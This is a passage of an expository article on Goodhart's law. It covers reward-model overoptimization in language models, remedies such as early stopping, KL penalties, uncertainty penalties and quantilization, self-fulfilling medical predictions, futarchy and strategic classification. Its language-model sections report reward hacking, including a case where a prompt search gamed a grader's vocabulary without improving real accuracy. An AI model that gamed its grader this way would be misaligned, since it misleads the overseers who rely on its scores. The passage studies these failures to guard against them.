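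They also offer a rule of thumb for heavy-tailed errors. If ρ is the correlation between score and V, keeping a smaller fraction of the options than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. By this rule, keeping less than the top 48 per cent can be counterproductive at a correlation of 0.9, and less than the top 14 per cent at 0.99. If V and the errors are both normal, there is no such limit, because expected V keeps rising as selection gets stricter. So we can't tell how selective to be from a correlation measured on ordinary cases unless we also know something about the tails.

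When the error depends on V, the result can be far worse than random choice. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which expected V falls without limit as the threshold rises, although the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of V. The errors in their case have a heavier tail where V is worse, so extreme scores come increasingly from options with very low V.

The strong form of Goodhart's law described by Majka and El-Mhamdi rests on a single constructed example, in which V can't be negative. V falls to zero faster when the errors have a lighter tail, because a huge error is likely only when V is close to zero, and with a lighter tail V has to be even closer to zero to produce an error of the same size. The example shows that lighter tails don't always make selection safer, but it isn't a general theorem about dependent errors.

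Their formula for normal distributions is a general result, and it also covers errors that depend on V. If V and e are jointly normal with mean zero, expected V at a high threshold m is roughly

m × (Var(V) + Cov(V, e)) / (Var(V) + Var(e) + 2 Cov(V, e))

The theorem assumes that V varies more than e, which keeps the numerator of this fraction positive. Suppose instead that V has a standard deviation of 1, e has a standard deviation of 2, and the correlation between them is −0.75. The fraction is then −0.5/2, so each extra point of score lowers expected V by a quarter of a point. Here the score and V are negatively correlated everywhere, so even a modest test on ordinary options would reveal the problem. The problem is harder to detect with blade designs because the score predicts V very well until the search reaches the thin tips.

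Making a predictor more accurate can even cap the benefit of selecting for high scores. Suppose the true value V is normal with standard deviation 1, and the score M is V plus an independent normal error with standard deviation 2. Expected V given the score is then M/5, which rises without limit as M rises. Now suppose the error is removed for every option whose V is above 1 or below −1. Very high scores then come almost entirely from options with V between −1 and 1, because only those can still be overestimated, so expected V can't rise past 1 however high the threshold goes.

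El-Mhamdi and Hoang illustrate a more realistic kind of dependence with a simulated recommender, a program that chooses what to show a user. The user has a fixed underlying taste, but each item shown shifts their current preference towards it. The designers' test underestimates this shift. Of 100,000 candidate programs, the one that did best on the test scored 61,099 but had a true value of 986. The highest true value of any candidate was 56,539. Test score and true value had a correlation of 0.8 across all the candidates. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the example suggestive rather than compelling, and their formula for user satisfaction probably exaggerates the effect. It gives up to 100,000 points for a single near-perfect match, so a program's total can depend on one or two lucky matches.

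### Measuring overoptimization in language models

Developers often train a language model against a reward model, a learned model that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when this training goes on too long. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) in place of people and treated its scores as V. This model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. Each smaller model's score was M.

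They searched for high scores in two ways. In best-of-n, the language model writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest M, as the blade manufacturer did. In reinforcement learning, the developer repeatedly adjusts the language model to produce high-scoring answers more often.

Gao and colleagues compared different amounts of search using the KL divergence, which measures how far the new distribution of answers has moved from the original one. It is the logarithm of how many times more likely each answer has become, averaged over the new answers. Under best-of-n, this is log n − (n − 1)/n, or 5.9 for a thousand answers and 10 for sixty thousand. They used its square root, d, as their measure of distance.

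In both methods V rose and then fell. Measured from the original model's average, it followed

best-of-n: V = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: V = d(α − β log d)

where α and β are constants fitted separately for each method. Setting the slope to zero gives the peaks. Best-of-n peaks at d = α/(2β), where V is α²/(4β), and its whole gain is gone at twice that distance. Reinforcement learning peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where V is βd, and its gain is gone at about 2.7 times that distance.

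These distances take very different amounts of work to reach. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain from best-of-n peaks at d = 2, which takes about 147 answers, and falls to zero at d = 4, which takes about 24 million. A developer who doubles n a few times beyond the peak would therefore lose little.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then checked that it predicted the results up to 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula can't be right at the very start, where it implies an infinitely steep gain. Larger reward models had a smaller β for both methods, so V peaked later and higher. Training on more comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from the search than one with 1.2 billion, but V peaked at almost the same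 distance for both.

Independent normal errors can't explain the fall in V, because V would then rise steadily with M. Gao and colleagues attribute part of the gap between M and V to regressional Goodhart, which affects α. They attribute most of the fall, captured by β, to extremal Goodhart, which occurs when the search reaches answers unlike those the reward model was trained on.

The experiment used the output of a learned model as V, so it did not measure any gap between that model and what people want. Its language models belonged to the GPT-3 family, which was too weak to manipulate a grader deliberately. Gao and colleagues warned that their formulas might not hold for models that could.

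### The shape of the curve and the amount of training data

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) claim in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that V follows one of four patterns as selection gets stronger. It rises throughout, falls throughout, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises. The claim covers best-of-n and some related methods, and it assumes that the true value is bounded and never negative.

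The blade designs are a counterexample. Their V rises until n is 11, falls until n is about 350, and rises again. Cutting off the most extreme values and adding a constant would satisfy the conditions without changing that pattern. The claim holds for best-of-n if the true value changes direction at most once as the score increases. Among the blades it changes direction twice, rising through the sound designs, dropping at the first thin-tipped one and then rising again. A developer therefore can't assume that V has only one peak, or that it will keep improving once it starts to recover from a decline.

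Khalaf and colleagues also show how to find the peak without running every search. The developer collects a sample of answers with both scores and true values, and ranks them by score. If an answer outscores a fraction u of the sample, best-of-n makes it n × u^(n−1) times as likely to be chosen as in a single random draw. Averaging the true values with these weights gives the expected V for any n. For n = 100, the top answer gets a weight of 100 and the median answer gets practically none.

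The test of this method used 800 prompts with 12,600 answers each. A large reward model again served as the truth, and small ones were trained to imitate it. In some runs V rose and then fell, and the method found the peak. In others the small model's scores were misleading from the start, so it was best not to select at all.

The estimate for a large n depends almost entirely on the few top-scoring answers in the sample, so it misses any error that the sample doesn't contain. A manufacturer that tested a hundred blades and found none with thin tips would conclude that V keeps rising with n.

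A newer result relates the best amount of search to the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, consider options whose true values are independent and normal with standard deviation σ. The developer has M comparisons between pairs of options (in this formula M is a count, not a score) and a KL budget of K. The gain over the original model then can't exceed

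σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the fraction of options that are relevant to a given prompt. The second limit comes from counting. M comparisons involve at most 2M options, of which about 2pM are relevant, and the data say nothing about the rest. The best of N independent normal values is typically no more than σ√(2 log N) above average, so no method of using the comparisons can get past that.

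K should therefore grow in proportion to log M. The paper also proves that a well-chosen set of comparisons can guarantee a gain of the same form with p√M in place of pM. The KL divergence of best-of-n is roughly log n, so ten times as many comparisons would justify about three to ten times as many answers per prompt.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues treated a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the truth and trained models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each trained model, they found the highest V that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 answers. With the smallest model and error-free comparisons, √log M explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in these peaks, √M explained 80 per cent and M explained 57 per cent. Log M explained 99.0 per cent, which is too close to the result for √log M to clearly favour either. For the two larger models,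 √log M fit significantly better than log M. With noisy comparisons, √log M explained 95 to 96 per cent.

These fits concern the height of the peak. The advice about how far to search comes from the theory, in which searching too far is wasteful but harmless. The theory's scores are the correct expected values given the comparisons, so an option nobody has compared gets an average score. A real reward model may give such an option a very high score, as the blade model did with thin tips.

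### Limits on search

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that limiting search is sometimes the only protection. Under their conditions, a very capable agent that maximizes a fixed, imperfect score for outcomes in a complex environment tends to make catastrophic choices, while random or simple behaviour is safe and limiting the agent's capability by the right amount gives valuable results. They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between two baselines. The higher baseline is the best an agent could do without knowing anything about the environment or its designer's wishes, and the lower one is what it would get by skilfully pursuing an unrelated goal.

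The practical difficulty is finding the right limit. The table applies four limits to the blade designs, each set as well as possible.

| Limit on search | Expected V | What the manufacturer must know |
|---|---|---|
| Stop early, at 11 designs | 1.1 | True values for a sample that includes thin tips |
| Penalize KL divergence from the original designs | 0.09 | How far from ordinary designs the scores stay reliable |
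| Discard unfamiliar designs, catching 90% of thin tips, then take the best of 70 | 2.0 | What familiar designs look like |
| Choose at random from the top 10% | 1.3 | Roughly what share of designs the model overrates |

Stopping early is the simplest remedy, and the sampling method above shows where to stop. Fresh labels allow a longer search. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the search into k stages, and retraining the reward model on new comparisons before each, adds βd log k to V. By their formula, the peak would be k times as far away and k times as high. They assume that α and β stay the same at every stage, and they expect the formula to fail if the stages become too short. The developer also has to pay for true values at each stage, and these must cover the kinds of answers the search has just reached.

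**Penalizing distance** does badly here because a large enough score outweighs the penalty. The best distribution under a KL penalty multiplies each design's original probability by exp(λM), where a higher λ means a weaker penalty. A typical thin-tipped design scores 7, so λ = 0.5 multiplies its probability by 33 relative to that of a design that scores 0. As λ increases, expected V reaches only 0.09 before falling to −1.75 at λ = 1. It recovers only when the penalty is so weak that it barely limits the search. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so it makes no difference whether the model overrates thin tips by 10 or by 1,000. Khalaf and colleagues get the same protection by replacing scores with percentiles before applying their version of the penalty.

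A KL penalty can also fail when errors are rare but enormous. Suppose one answer in a million has a faulty score of 10,000. Raising its share of the output to 1 per cent adds 100 to the average score, but the KL divergence is only 0.08, less than half that of best-of-2. Majka and El-Mhamdi cite a general proof that, when scores are heavy-tailed, there is always some way of producing answers that has a very high score and a small KL penalty but a low true value. A penalty based on the square of the ratio between each answer's new and old probabilities would be large here, because the faulty answer has become ten thousand times as likely.

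In Gao and colleagues' experiment, a KL penalty made V level off sooner but didn't raise V at any given distance, so it had the same effect as stopping early. They cautioned that this might depend on their training settings. Wahi points out that a small change can make an error common if the error is already close to ordinary behaviour. In one production system he describes, an automatic search rewrote a language model's instructions to use the grader's preferred vocabulary. The share of explanations that passed the grader rose from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent, but the system's precision in identifying defects didn't change.

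**Subtracting uncertainty** lowers the scores of options that the model is likely to score inaccurately. It is similar to disbelieving an extreme reading, but the reason for doubt is the option's unfamiliar features rather than its score. Yu, Wu and Block (2026) tested a version for best-of-n in *From Curiosity to Caution*. They trained a second network to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of typical answers. This network's errors are small on answers like those it has seen and larger on unusual ones, so they subtracted a multiple of its error from each answer's score.

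The language model, Llama-3.2-3B, generated up to 512 answers to each problem. The problems came from GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH-500 (harder mathematics) and BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning). The second network learned only from GSM8K answers. Each cell gives the percentage of correct choices, first at the best number of answers and then at 512.

| Chosen by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
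|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 79.3, then 71.5 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 17.3, then 1.7 |
| Reward model minus uncertainty | 82.6, then 81.1 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |
| Lowest uncertainty alone | 81.3, then 80.3 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. Yu and colleagues' figures show a small drop from the peak, although they say accuracy rose steadily with the number of answers. On the two harder sets, choosing the most familiar answer without using the reward model worked best. The penalty may therefore help partly by favouring conventional answers, regardless of the reward model's errors. In one case, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer that did not follow the required format first out of a thousand, and the penalty moved it to 996th.

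The method needs typical answers, and it needs true values only to choose how much uncertainty to subtract. It works only if overrated options look unfamiliar and good ones don't. A more elaborate second network reproduced the reward model's representations more accurately but led to worse choices, probably because it could reproduce strange answers too. In the blade example, a filter that catches 90 per cent of thin tips raises the highest expected V from 1.1 to 2.0, which is reached by searching about 70 designs instead of 11. The highest-scoring of a thousand designs would still have an expected V of about −0.5, because some thin tips get past the filter.

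**Sampling from the top fraction**, or quantilization, means choosing at random from the highest-scoring fraction q of ordinary options. No option is then more than 1/q times as likely to be chosen as it would be in a random draw from all of them. If harm is measured so that it is never negative, average harm can therefore rise by at most a factor of 1/q, whatever the model's errors. For example, if 1 per cent of ordinary blade designs have a thin tip, a design chosen from the top tenth has at most a 10 per cent chance of having one.

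Best-of-10 has a similar guarantee, since it makes no design more than ten times as likely. But choosing from the top tenth gives an expected V of 1.3, compared with 1.1 for best-of-10, because the sound designs in the top tenth average 1.8 and the best sound design in a batch of ten averages 1.5. Once the batch is large enough to represent the ordinary designs, generating a million more leaves the risk of choosing from the top tenth at 10 per cent, whereas taking the single best of them would almost certainly select a thin tip.

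The manufacturer still has to choose q. Choosing from the top 5 per cent gives an expected V of 1.1, and choosing from the top 2 per cent gives −0.2. The top 1 per cent consists almost entirely of thin tips and gives −3. The guarantee also depends on ordinary options being reasonably safe. If one ordinary design in a thousand would kill someone, choosing from the top tenth could raise the chance of picking such a design to one in a hundred.

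## Acting on a prediction when the action changes the outcome

A doctor who learns that a patient will probably die may change the treatment, which may change whether the patient dies. Scoring a blade design, by contrast, doesn't change how well the blade performs. Causal Goodhart occurs in settings like the doctor's, when acting on a measure breaks its relation to V. The decision-maker needs to know what will happen under a new action, but past cases show only what happened under the old ones.

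### Observing a feature and imposing it

People with high vitamin D levels are about 56 per cent as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the blogger Dynomight points out that people with high levels are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke. Randomized trials suggest that taking vitamin D reduces the risk of death only slightly, if at all.

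Statisticians write do(B) for making B happen. P(death | high vitamin D) is the probability of death among people observed to have a high vitamin D level, while P(death | do(high vitamin D)) is the probability among people whose level we raise. An insurer setting a premium can use the first probability, but someone deciding whether to take a supplement needs the second.

In the mid-1990s, researchers tested whether machine-learning models could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou et al., 2015) reports that a program that produced readable rules learned that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than others.

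The pattern was real. According to the project's doctors, hospitals usually admitted asthma patients with pneumonia directly to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. A hospital that treated them as outpatients because of their low risk would have taken away the care that made their risk low. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a later talk on the case, adds that the doctors thought asthma patients probably also sought help sooner.

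The most accurate models in the project were neural networks, but nobody could tell how they reached their predictions. On one set of patients, they had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler formula. (AUC is the chance that a model rates a random patient who died as riskier than a random survivor.) The researchers knew how to correct a network for asthma, but they didn't know what similar patterns it might have learned, so they chose logistic regression for the trial.

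Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a readable model on 9,847 of the project's patients and tested it on another 4,352. It also rated asthma as protective, along with chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, perhaps for the same reason. The researchers suggest deleting such a term or having an expert redraw it. Either change removes an obvious danger, but if nearly all asthma patients received intensive care, the data can't show how high their risk would be without it.

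### A forecast that makes itself true

Suppose 60 per cent of patients with some illness survive with treatment and 20 per cent survive without it. Doctors have been treating half of them, chosen more or less at random, so the record shows 40 per cent survival. A model trained on this record predicts a 40 per cent chance of survival for every such patient. The hospital then adopts a rule that denies treatment to anyone whose predicted chance of survival is below 50 per cent.

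| | Share treated | Predicted survival, M | Actual survival, V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rule | 50% | 40% | 40% |
| First year of the rule | 0% | 40% | 20% |
| After retraining | 0% | 20% | 20% |

In the first year the model looks 20 points too optimistic, so the hospital retrains it on the new cases. The retrained model is perfectly calibrated. It also appears to justify the rule, because patients with a 20 per cent chance look like even worse candidates for treatment, although treating everyone would save another 40 patients in every hundred.

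The result depends on the share of patients doctors treated before the model was built. If that share is p, survival is 20 + 40p per cent, which exceeds 50 when p is above three-quarters. A hospital that had treated 80 per cent of the same patients would have recorded 52 per cent survival. The same rule would then have led it to treat everyone, raising survival to 60 per cent, and both hospitals would have ended up with accurate models.

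*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar hypothetical case involving ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to blood outside the body. A hospital offers ECMO only to patients with at least a 10 per cent predicted chance of survival. The model predicts 9 per cent for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant, so the patient doesn't get ECMO and dies. After retraining, the prediction for such patients falls to zero. If ECMO later improves enough to save them, the hospital won't find out, just as a bank doesn't learn whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

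*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (2024) extends the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" to predictions that don't change the outcome. If a patient would have died even with treatment, withholding it doesn't cause the death, but doctors still can't tell from the death whether treatment would have worked.

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. In the worked example, this would keep the prediction near 40 per cent, still below the threshold, so the hospital would go on denying treatment. The paper also suggests looking at patients whom doctors treated despite a poor prediction. Those cases would show the 60 per cent survival rate, provided the doctors hadn't picked the most promising patients.

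### Accurate models that do harm

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can even become better at telling patients apart while it harms them. In the paper's hypothetical example, a clinic wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. It predicts six-month survival from how fast each tumour grows, and gives radiotherapy only to patients with slow-growing tumours, who live longer. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the clinic withdraws it from the patients who benefit most.

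In an invented example, 60 per cent of patients with slow-growing tumours survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 40 per cent survive with it and 20 per cent without. If the two groups are equally large and the clinic used to treat everyone, the new rule lowers overall survival from 50 to 40 per cent. The AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the groups' survival rates now differ more.

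Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a model that divides patients into two groups, in a clinic that previously treated everyone or no one. Basing treatment on the model changes it for only one group, so a change in AUC shows whether that group's outcomes moved towards or away from the other's.

| Who gets treatment under the new rule | Who got it before | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
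| Patients with a good forecast | Everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Patients with a good forecast | No one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients at high risk | No one | Harmful | Beneficial |

In the paper's simulations, a harmful rule could raise the AUC by more than 0.1 without any extreme treatment effects. The paper offers the table as a way to detect harm afterwards and recommends testing a new model's effect on patients before relying on it.

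They also prove that if a model is well calibrated both on the old records and after the clinic starts using it, the rule has made no difference to outcomes. Either treatment stayed the same, or it changed only for patients on whom it had no effect. The theorem doesn't cover the worked example, because doctors had treated half of the patients, but similar reasoning applies. The first model forecast survival under the old practice, so if nothing else changed, its 20-point error in the first year measured the harm that the rule did. That harm continued after retraining removed the error.

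### A warning that makes itself false

A useful prediction can look wrong because people act on it successfully. In another example from Balcarcel and colleagues, a model predicts that a patient with sepsis will develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Doctors give fluids and hydrocortisone, the patient's blood pressure does not fall that low, and the model appears to have overestimated the risk.

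Suppose that 40 per cent of such patients would develop low blood pressure without extra care and 10 per cent with it, and that the model raises an alarm when the predicted risk is 30 per cent or more. Once doctors respond to the alarms, only 10 per cent of the patients develop low blood pressure. If the hospital retrains the model on these cases, the model predicts a risk of 10 per cent and raises no alarm. Doctors then stop giving the extra care, the rate returns to 40 per cent, and the model starts raising alarms again after the next retraining.

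The asthma record arose in much the same way, except that doctors made the original prediction. They expected a high risk, so they gave care that made it low.

### Performative prediction

In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. Their framework also covers people who alter their data to get a better score. Each model θ has its own distribution of cases, D(θ), which arises when people act on that model's predictions. Let L(θ, D) be the average loss, or penalty for errors, when model θ predicts cases from D.

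- A model θ is **performatively stable** if no other model θ′ has a lower L(θ′, D(θ)). It predicts as well as possible on the cases that its own use produces, so retraining returns the same model.
- A model θ is **performatively optimal** if no other model θ′ has a lower L(θ′, D(θ′)). This comparison judges each model on the cases that its own use would produce.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. The same arithmetic applies to a music site that displays forecasts of how many listeners will like each song. Suppose the site has two equally common kinds of song. Without forecasts, 70 per cent of listeners would like songs of the first kind and 30 per cent would like songs of the second. Forecasts influence listeners slightly, so each point a forecast is above or below 50 moves the true figure 0.2 points in the same direction.

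If the site forecasts 50 + t for the popular kind and 50 − t for the other, the true figures are 50 ± (20 + 0.2t). The forecasts are right when t = 20 + 0.2t, which gives t = 20/(1 − 0.2) = 25. The stable forecasts are therefore 75 and 25 per cent.

The average squared error is lowest at t = 20/(1 − 0.4) = 33.3. The site then forecasts 83 and 17 per cent, while the true figures are 77 and 23. These forecasts are wrong by almost 7 points, yet their average squared error is 0.183, against 0.188 for the stable ones. The exaggerated forecasts make listeners agree with one another more, so each listener's reaction is easier to predict.

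"Optimal" here refers only to prediction error. In the hospital example, denying treatment and predicting 20 per cent survival gives an average squared error of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Treating everyone and predicting 60 per cent gives 0.24. The prediction of 20 per cent is therefore both stable and optimal, although it produces the most deaths. A hospital that wants to save lives has to compare survival under each rule.

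Repeated retraining reaches a stable model when people don't react too strongly to predictions. If the music site starts with t = 20, retraining gives 24, then 24.8, then 24.96, and each round cuts the distance from 25 to a fifth. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

where ε limits how far the distribution of cases can move per unit change in the model. β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the model or the data change, and γ is the least rate at which that slope rises as the model changes. Each retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ.

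A sharp threshold breaks this condition because a tiny change in the prediction can switch the treatment on or off, which is why retraining the sepsis alarm never converges. In a simpler example from Perdomo and colleagues, an event happens whenever its forecast is below 50 per cent and never otherwise, so retraining alternates forever between forecasts of 0 and 100 per cent. The model that denied treatment also had a sharp threshold but did converge, so convergence does not show that a rule works well.

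Under conditions similar to those for convergence, the gap between stable and optimal models is at most proportional to ε. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that in general neither stability nor optimality implies the other. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) points out that stable models can be far from optimal and develops methods that minimize the performative error directly.

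### Choosing by conditional prediction markets

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed amount, such as $1, if an event happens, so the price serves as a forecast. A conditional market cancels all bets and refunds them unless a stated condition holds. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed governing by such markets, a system he calls futarchy. For example, a company could run one market to forecast its share price if the board fires the chief executive and another to forecast it if the board keeps him, then choose the option with the higher price.

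Critics object that the choice reveals information. In Dynomight's example, firing a company's chief executive would slightly help the company, but traders suspect that the board's chair hates him. If she fires him, she may also harm the company in other ways to reduce his wealth, so the price conditional on firing him will be low. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* (2015) compares this problem to confounding in medical studies, where a common cause makes a treatment and an outcome occur together.

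Choosing the action by market price doesn't necessarily help. In Dynomight's example, coin A lands heads 60 per cent of the time. Coin B has a 59 per cent chance of always landing heads, and otherwise always lands tails. The organizer flips the coin with the higher price, pays $1 per contract on that coin if it lands heads, and cancels the other market and refunds its traders. If traders will learn coin B's type before the market closes, a contract on B pays $1 if B always lands heads and is refunded if it doesn't, so it is worth buying at almost any price below $1.

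When someone ran this experiment, traders bid coin B far above coin A, according to Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*. The organizer revealed the coin's type a day before the close, so the final prices were right. Dynomight then described a version in which the mistake can last until the end. Each day the market has a 1-in-30 chance of closing and an equal chance of revealing coin B's type. A contract on B is therefore equally likely to reach the close or the revelation first, and its fair price p satisfies

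p = 0.5 × 0.59 + 0.5 × (0.59 + 0.41p)

which gives about 74 cents. If the market closes before the revelation, the organizer flips the worse coin. By the same calculation, coin B would outprice coin A even if its chance of always landing heads were only 43 per cent.

Hanson agrees that such prices mislead, but replies that the bias arises only if new information arrives after traders set prices and before someone decides. Organizers can avoid this by letting insiders trade and by announcing the decision just before they make it. If they don't know when they will decide, they can hold a market before each possible decision and include "wait" as an option.

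In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson also proposes randomly rejecting about 5 per cent of the changes that a market would otherwise have accepted. He says this should give good estimates of the outcomes of not adopting a change, though estimates of the outcomes of adopting one might still be biased. A commenter asked whether the prices would have to be conditional on the rejection being random, and they probably would. If the market would otherwise accept 50 of 100 proposals, the other 50 are rejected because of their prices and only about 2.5 at random, so random rejections make up less than 5 per cent of the total.

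*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that the bias can persist even when the market makes the decision. Its example is a proposal to build a wasteful bronze bull as a monument to prosperity. If traders believe that the market would approve the bull only when the economy is strong, they treat approval as a sign of good times and bid up the price conditional on approval, which leads the market to approve the bull. The example shows that such a belief could sustain itself, but the article offers only circumstantial evidence that real markets behave this way.

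The article also objects to settling bets only in randomly decided cases, which should in principle give causal estimates. Suppose officials decide 1 per cent of cases by a coin flip, settle only those bets, and otherwise choose the contractor with the higher price 80 per cent of the time. A contractor that pushed up its own price would risk its stake in only half a per cent of cases. It could stake about 158 times the contract's value before its expected losses exceeded its gains. Honest traders would have little reason to tie up their money betting against it, though letting them use the same money in many such markets might help.

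The two sides therefore agree that randomization can reveal causal effects, but they disagree about how much randomization a useful market would need. Dynomight still favours conditional markets as a source of observational evidence, which decision-makers should treat as sceptically as any other correlation.

### What to ask for before acting

Before using a predictor to choose an action, the decision-maker should ask for a separate forecast for each action. Balcarcel and colleagues call this prediction under intervention. In the hospital example, the forecasts would be 60 per cent survival with treatment and 20 per cent without, which clearly favours treatment. If treatment is scarce, the difference between the forecasts matters more than either one alone. The cancer clinic should have given radiotherapy to patients with fast-growing tumours, who gained 20 points from it, instead of those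 with slow-growing tumours, who gained nothing.

The best source for those forecasts is a randomized trial, because chance decides who gets the treatment. Making them from ordinary records requires knowing everything important that affected both the choice of treatment and the outcome. If doctors had mainly treated the healthier patients, for example, the gap between 60 and 20 per cent would overstate the benefit.

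Researchers can also test the rule as a whole. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend randomly giving some caregivers access to the model and comparing their patients' average outcomes with those of the other caregivers' patients. Caruana and colleagues note that randomizing patients' care to collect better data is usually unethical, but withholding an unproven model is easier to justify. But such trials can take years, and Balcarcel and colleagues warn that the model may be out of date by the end.

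If a trial is impossible and a treatment rule has a sharp cut-off, a hospital can estimate the effect of treatment by comparing patients just above the cut-off with patients just below it. The two groups should be similar in most respects other than treatment, but the comparison provides little evidence about patients far from the cut-off. A hospital with no causal evidence can still use the original forecast of 40 per cent survival to plan staffing under its existing practice, but not to justify denying anyone treatment.

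## Using a predictor that other people can game

The patients in the hospital examples did nothing to change their forecasts. But many predictors score people who would gain from a more favorable prediction and can change the predictor's inputs. Changing those inputs is gaming if V does not change to match. A student who studies for an exam is not gaming it, because her knowledge rises with her mark.

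### Who can exploit a predictor

To game a predictor, the person being scored needs to know which feature counts and in which direction, but not the exact formula. She also needs a way to change that feature, and the more favorable prediction has to be worth the trouble.

People can also exploit a predictor without altering any of the cases, by choosing which ones it sees. Suppose a land agent earns a larger commission on hilltops and knows that the survey firm's predictions for them are 100 too high. If he offers the cooperative mostly hilltops, it will probably choose one. Manheim and Garrabrant relate such cases to Campbell's law, which holds that using a social indicator for decisions creates pressure to corrupt it. They distinguish these cases from "cobra effects", where the decision-maker creates the motive by offering a reward. The name comes from a possibly untrue story that British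 officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the money.

Once people are rewarded for a feature, its accuracy depends on how easily they can change it. Past accuracy doesn't measure this, because it was recorded when people had little reason to change the feature. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites two examples from anti-poverty programmes. In Indonesia, adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census led people to under-report owning one by 16 per cent in a later survey. In Colombia, local officials learned the formula that decided who qualified for benefits, and the resulting manipulation was equivalent to 7 per cent of the national health and social security budget.

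Choosing features by their past accuracy can make a predictor easier to game. Björkegren and colleagues simulated a case with two features, where the more predictive one was also much easier to fake. LASSO, a standard method that drops less useful features, first dropped the one that was harder to fake.

### Strategic classification

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) begins with the finding that children from homes with more books do better at school. A school could select pupils by the number of books in their homes, but parents who knew this could fill an attic with unread books.

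"Strategic Classification" models the problem as a game between a Jury, which publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people, and a Contestant, who sees the rule and can then alter his features at a cost. The Contestant gets 1 if accepted and −1 if rejected, minus the cost of the alteration, so if he would otherwise be rejected, he games the rule whenever he can gain acceptance at a cost below 2. The Jury wants to classify as many people as possible correctly, judged by their original features. In the more realistic version of the game, the Jury knows the costs and learns everything else from labelled examples, while the Contestant knows only the costs and the published rule.

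Suppose the school wants pupils whose families would own more than 100 books anyway, and every family would buy as many as 39 extra books to secure a place. If the school sets the pass mark at 100, every family that started with more than 60 books gets in. If it sets the mark at 140, only families that started with more than 100 will buy enough to pass. The school then accepts exactly the pupils it wanted, though many of their families had to buy useless books.

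For costs like these, where the cost of moving is the cost of reaching the new state minus the value of the old one, Hardt and colleagues prove that the Jury can efficiently learn a nearly optimal rule. For costs in general, even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so there is probably no fast method. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) treats the game as a case of performative prediction and also describes finding its best rule as intractable. On spam-review data from a Brazilian social network, Hardt and colleagues' method beat a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming, and also when their estimates of the spammers' costs were somewhat wrong.

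The higher pass mark works only if every family is willing to buy the same number of extra books. If rich families would buy up to 60 and poor families up to 20, a mark of 140 admits rich families who started with more than 80 books, but poor families only if they started with more than 120.

### When some people game more easily than others

We can calculate the damage from unequal gaming when the school predicts each pupil's later results instead of setting a pass mark. Let z be the number of books a family would own anyway and V the pupil's later results, both measured in standard deviations from their averages. Suppose V = z, so that books predicted results perfectly before anyone had a reason to buy them.

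The school observes x, the number of books after any gaming, and gives it a weight w. Each extra unit of x then raises the prediction by w. Let c now stand for how easily a family can game, and suppose that adding a units costs a²/(2c), so each further unit costs more than the last. The family's gain is wa − a²/(2c), which is highest at a = wc. The school therefore observes

x = z + wc

Suppose c is independent of z and also has a variance of 1. For example, half the families might be rich, with c = 4, and half poor, with c = 2. The school lowers its intercept to remove the average effect of gaming, which leaves the error

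e = M − V = (w − 1)z + w²(c − average c)

and the error variance

(1 − w)² + w⁴

The first term is the error from giving too little weight to real differences between pupils. The second comes from differences in how much their families game the predictor.

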